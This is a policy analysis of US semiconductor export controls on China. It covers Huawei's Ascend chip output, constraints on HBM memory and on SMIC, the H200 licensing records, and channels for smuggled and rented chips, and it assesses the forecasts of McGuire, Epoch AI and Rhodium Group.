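Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production through the end of 2025 would have used up about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and memory smuggled during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Epoch AI expects the whole stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026. It breaks down that year's 1.5 million Ascends as follows.

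| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Epoch AI also inferred the type of memory in the 950PR. Huawei describes it as HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the low-power memory found in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies.

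If Epoch AI is right, Huawei partly got around the memory shortage by using slower memory in half of its chips. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, and predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure.

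As a result, the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt, which depends mostly on computing power. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which uses these estimates, calculates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. In McGuire's median case, Huawei reaches roughly that level in 2027. His projections start from chip counts and do not model memory supply, so even his median may be too high if smuggling stops and Huawei does not extend its use of slower memory.

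SMIC may still be more of a bottleneck than SemiAnalysis expected. Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), although the utilization figure also covers its older processes.

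Such a shortage is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. At the yields in the first table, all of Huawei's Ascends for 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month, even if SMIC made every die. The 50 million phone chips that McGuire says Huawei makes each year would take another 13,000. Together, that is well under half of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC. The more likely explanation seems to be that SMIC's yields or capacity are lower than these estimates assume, though other Chinese designers may be ordering enormous quantities.

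McGuire's position shifted between his two main texts. In the interview, he agreed with SemiAnalysis about memory but added that logic dies would probably become a constraint at higher volumes. In the December article, he mentioned the HBM shortage only briefly and focused mostly on SMIC's equipment. The interview fits the evidence for 2026 better. The article's emphasis may fit the end of the decade, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to be more plentiful and weak logic dies to hold Huawei back more.

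### Controls or difficulty?

The history of the Ascend 910 suggests that the controls mattered a great deal. McGuire told ChinaTalk that after Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, it made no AI chips until 2024. But according to his own article, TSMC was illicitly making Ascend dies again in 2023, so the gap was probably closer to three years than four.

That correction supports McGuire's argument. Huawei's production stopped when it lost access to TSMC and recovered when it regained access through a shell company. The general difficulty of chipmaking did not change in between, so it can't easily explain both events.

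The same history is weaker evidence about chip quality. McGuire blames the later chips' poor performance on Huawei's reliance on domestic production. But if TSMC made most of their dies, as he suspects, SMIC's shortcomings can't be the main reason. Huawei was buying 7 nm wafers from TSMC while Nvidia had moved to denser processes. Export controls probably still contributed, because they kept Huawei from openly ordering those newer processes, but that has little to do with SMIC's tools.

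The difficulty of making advanced chips explains much of SMIC's lag. McGuire says China was already two generations behind the leaders in making logic chips in 2019, before most of the controls, and that the gap has since grown to three. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China had been trying to build its own lithography machines since a 2006 national science plan, long before the controls. McGuire accepts some of this, and told ChinaTalk that China was struggling "partly because it's hard". Nobody can know whether SMIC would have caught up with free access to EUV machines, but only three companies were at the frontier in 2019, and all of them could buy whatever equipment they wanted.

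Some of the shortfall may also have been a commercial choice. Patel and colleagues note that SMIC's poor yields on large dies made phone processors the better business, so SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to Ascends. They blame the low yields partly on the controls, which would make the controls a factor in that choice.

The effect of the HBM controls is clearer, because Chinese companies were buying huge quantities of foreign memory until the month the ban took effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. That is probably too high, because to make five million with half of SMIC's estimated capacity and a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would need 43 percent of its 910C dies to work, more than twice the 18 percent in the first table. With the 950's smaller dies, it would need only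 24 percent. Either way, Huawei could have made many more chips than it did if it had had unlimited HBM.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in 2025 that export controls can at best slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC, not stop them. The controls also bring SMIC customers who have no other supplier. James reports that SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36 percent higher than a year earlier and that its profit nearly tripled, which leaves it more money for expansion.

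Controls stay effective longer on products that are harder to copy. Lithography is the hardest, and HBM looks easier. CXMT is about two generations behind the leading memory makers, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM, counting only Chinese supply, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The HBM control, which limits Huawei most today, will therefore probably be the first to lose much of its effect.

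## What loosening the controls would do

The United States could loosen its controls by letting China buy finished AI chips, HBM or chipmaking tools. Finished chips would help Chinese AI companies immediately but would not help Huawei's own production. HBM would let Huawei complete more chips from the dies it can already get. Once SMIC had installed the tools and learned to run them, they would increase the number or quality of the dies for years.

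Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, asked McGuire which changes would most help Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. McGuire put memory first, whether it came from Washington allowing HBM exports again or from CXMT becoming able to make large amounts itself. He put chipmaking tools second, and thought China could still buy enough of them to greatly expand its 7 nm production and make a substantial number of chips at 5 nm. He expected China to remain far behind even then, but asked why the United States should take the risk.

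This ranking does not include finished chips because Schneider asked about Chinese manufacturers. Finished chips became McGuire's main concern two months later, when the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200.

### Three million H200s

Until then, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China was the H20, a deliberately weakened version of the H200. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

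McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would equal about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year. He did not think this was extravagant, since China had provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The table compares those sales with Huawei's output in his aggressive case.

| | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP |
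|---|---|---|---|
| H200s sold to China, 2026 | 3 million | 15,800 | 47 billion |
| Huawei, 2026 | 2 million | 10,350 (average) | 21 billion |
| Huawei, 2027 | 4 million | 8,000 | 32 billion |

The H200s alone would provide 2.3 times as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 chips and 1.5 times as much as its 2027 chips. The H200s and Huawei's production together would give China about 68 billion TPP in 2026. To make that much in a year, Huawei would need to produce about 4.3 million Ascend 960s, which McGuire did not expect to be widely available until 2028. This is probably why he concluded that China could not match the 2026 total until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In his median case, it would take longer.

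Huawei has since moved the first 960 up to early 2027, but that hardly changes when it could reach 68 billion. To do so in 2027, it would have to make more 960s in their first year than the four million chips of all kinds in McGuire's aggressive case.

McGuire also predicted that the H200s would allow China to build some of the largest AI data centres in the world. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the three million equally, each would get 750,000. A company that put all of its chips in one place would have a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. For China as a whole, on McGuire's figures, 750,000 H200s would add computing power equal to 57 percent of Huawei's aggressive-case output for 2026.

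McGuire expected effects outside China too. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he knew of no large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran. He attributed this to the shortage of chips. He thought that with enough H200s at home, China could offer subsidised data centres to developing countries, using either Nvidia's chips or the Huawei chips that Nvidia's had freed up.

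To show how little China had to spare, McGuire wrote that the 35,000 GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 equalled half of Huawei's output that year, even in his aggressive case. That looks too high, because at the B300's TPP of 54,000 they would equal about a fifth of Huawei's output, or 37 percent if each GB300 counts as the two processors it contains. China would still have had little to export, but the same shortage makes the prediction doubtful. McGuire says Chinese demand for computing power is growing exponentially, so Chinese companies might well use every H200 at home and still keep their Huawei chips.

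### What happened to the approved chips

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department refused applications to export H200 chips to China almost automatically. It then began to judge them case by case. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. China could buy no more than half as many chips as American customers did, and the US government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

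On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

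The records also cover AMD's chips, so not all of these were H200s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists, by buyer, approvals for 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD.

The applications suggest that three million was a realistic guess at what American companies hoped to sell. The government approved about a quarter of what they asked for. If each approved chip counts as one H100, that equals Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total chip production in 2026.

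Few of the chips seem to have arrived. The tables, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as H200 buyers, so even if each had received 10,000, the total would be about 100,000, a thirtieth of the number McGuire assumed.

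Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $24,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

McGuire's forecast therefore remains largely untested, since it assumed that China would receive millions of chips. The stockpile in Hong Kong could still matter, because it has about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production, and Beijing could decide to let it into the mainland.

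### Bargaining or policy?

McGuire had not expected Beijing to keep refusing chips like this. China had already turned down the weaker H20 in 2025, and he told ChinaTalk that this was most likely a negotiating ploy to get better chips. He thought it would be foolish for China to refuse chips that would help its companies, which badly needed computing power. He did not believe that China had refused the H20 for fear of hidden backdoors, because it still seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which could contain them just as easily.

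If the refusal was a ploy, it succeeded when the United States approved the H200. Beijing then restricted the H200 as well. It may be holding out for Blackwell, and it has let in enough H200s to suggest that it does not object to them absolutely. But leaving 600,000 chips in a warehouse would be an expensive bargaining tactic. Reuters gives the more likely explanation, which is that Beijing does not want to depend more heavily on American technology.

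McGuire raised another possibility, which fits the events of 2026 better. He thought China's leaders might be overestimating how many chips their own industry could make, because officials in an authoritarian system have little reason to bring them bad news. In that case, the refusals could be sincere but mistaken. He was happy to let China try to make its own chips, provided it had to do so without large amounts of American equipment.

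Beijing's behaviour also bears on the most common argument against the controls, that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this view to Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry. They argue that tighter controls would push China to develop its own chips sooner, and that the United States would lose the chance to keep China dependent on American computing power.

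McGuire argues that China does not have to choose between Huawei and Nvidia, because its government can reserve enough of the market to guarantee the sale of every chip Huawei makes and let Nvidia supply the rest. Schneider pointed out that China had done much the same in shipbuilding, electric vehicles and phones, where domestic suppliers gained market share as their capacity grew. On this view, selling H200s would give China more computing power without weakening its efforts to replace them.

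So far the evidence favours McGuire on this point. The United States offered China much better chips, and Beijing responded by protecting its own industry even more strictly than he had thought sensible. A more generous offer seems unlikely to have made Beijing give up on Huawei. The controls probably push Chinese AI companies towards Huawei's software, but Beijing's import restrictions now have the same effect.

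American companies lose sales because of the controls. McGuire replies that Nvidia can barely meet demand in the United States, which implies that it will sell most of the chips it does not sell to China to other buyers. This is convincing as long as the shortage lasts. If supply caught up with demand, the controls would cost Nvidia much more.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A more serious problem for McGuire's analysis is that Chinese companies also use chips from foreign firms. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026, although the smuggled chips built up over a longer period.

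The Megaspeed case suggests how such chips can get past the controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later the owners of Megaspeed, a cloud company, transferred it to a new Singapore entity. Within four days it was a certified Nvidia cloud provider, McGuire writes, citing the New York Times. It had no customers or experience, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

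Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. The case is good evidence of a route around the controls, but it does not show how much computing power reached China that way.

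Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which was legal until November 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August US officials were studying how they did so, after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

McGuire knew about both channels when he wrote his CFR article. He claimed only that the H200s would add two to three years' worth to the computing power China could "legally acquire domestically", which excludes smuggled chips and those rented abroad. He also regards renting as less dangerous than buying. He told ChinaTalk that in a conflict the United States could cut off Chinese companies that relied on American cloud providers, whereas China could divide chips it had bought between military and commercial uses as it liked.

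But McGuire's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies can use. Rhodium Group measures that more directly, by comparing all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can reach, including what they rent or smuggle. China's position looks much less desperate on this measure, which puts the American lead in 2027 at about six times, while McGuire's 4 percent is equivalent to a lead of 25 times. However, McGuire's figure covers one year's production by two companies, while Rhodium's covers all accumulated computing power.

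Rhodium estimates that the 2027 gap would double to twelve times if the United States strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. If the American total is the same in both cases, half the computing power Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 depends on channels Washington could close. This weakens the case for using domestic output to measure Chinese strength, but it supports McGuire's belief that American chips make a great difference to China.

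Rhodium also modelled a more transactional policy, under which Chinese firms would rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. This resembles the compromise McGuire had discussed with ChinaTalk, though he was not sure it was a good idea. The table gives the American lead in 2030 under each policy.

| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
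| Access through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would more than triple the lead if Chinese production grew slowly, but would only raise it from three times to five times if production grew quickly. Controls on finished chips therefore achieve much more when controls on memory and tools also work, which is a good argument for keeping all of them, as McGuire insists. Rhodium considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies most likely, partly because the United States fears Chinese retaliation.

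### The new rule and the bills McGuire supports

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that closed much of the rental channel. It prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the AI chips they may not buy. It also requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Haslam (2026) explained in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that the rule was meant to stop companies from using the cloud to get around the physical controls. A week later the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

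McGuire called the rule a positive step but wants more. He argues that investigators should work with Nvidia and its customers to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres, because nobody can judge the damage without that number. He also points to a remaining loophole that lets companies sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, may have supplied Megaspeed.

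He also supports two bills in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, with a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). By December, McGuire described the ban as lasting at least 18 months. The ban would stop the administration from allowing sales of chips more advanced than the H200, but would not by itself reverse the decision to allow H200 sales.

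The MATCH Act deals with tools, the second danger in McGuire's ranking. It would ban the export of all ASML's immersion DUV machines to China, including the models that Dutch rules still allow. The same committee approved it in April, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). On 5 December 2026 McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass both bills by the end of the year, though it had not yet done so. The ban would work only if the Netherlands agreed to it or the United States could enforce its own rules there.
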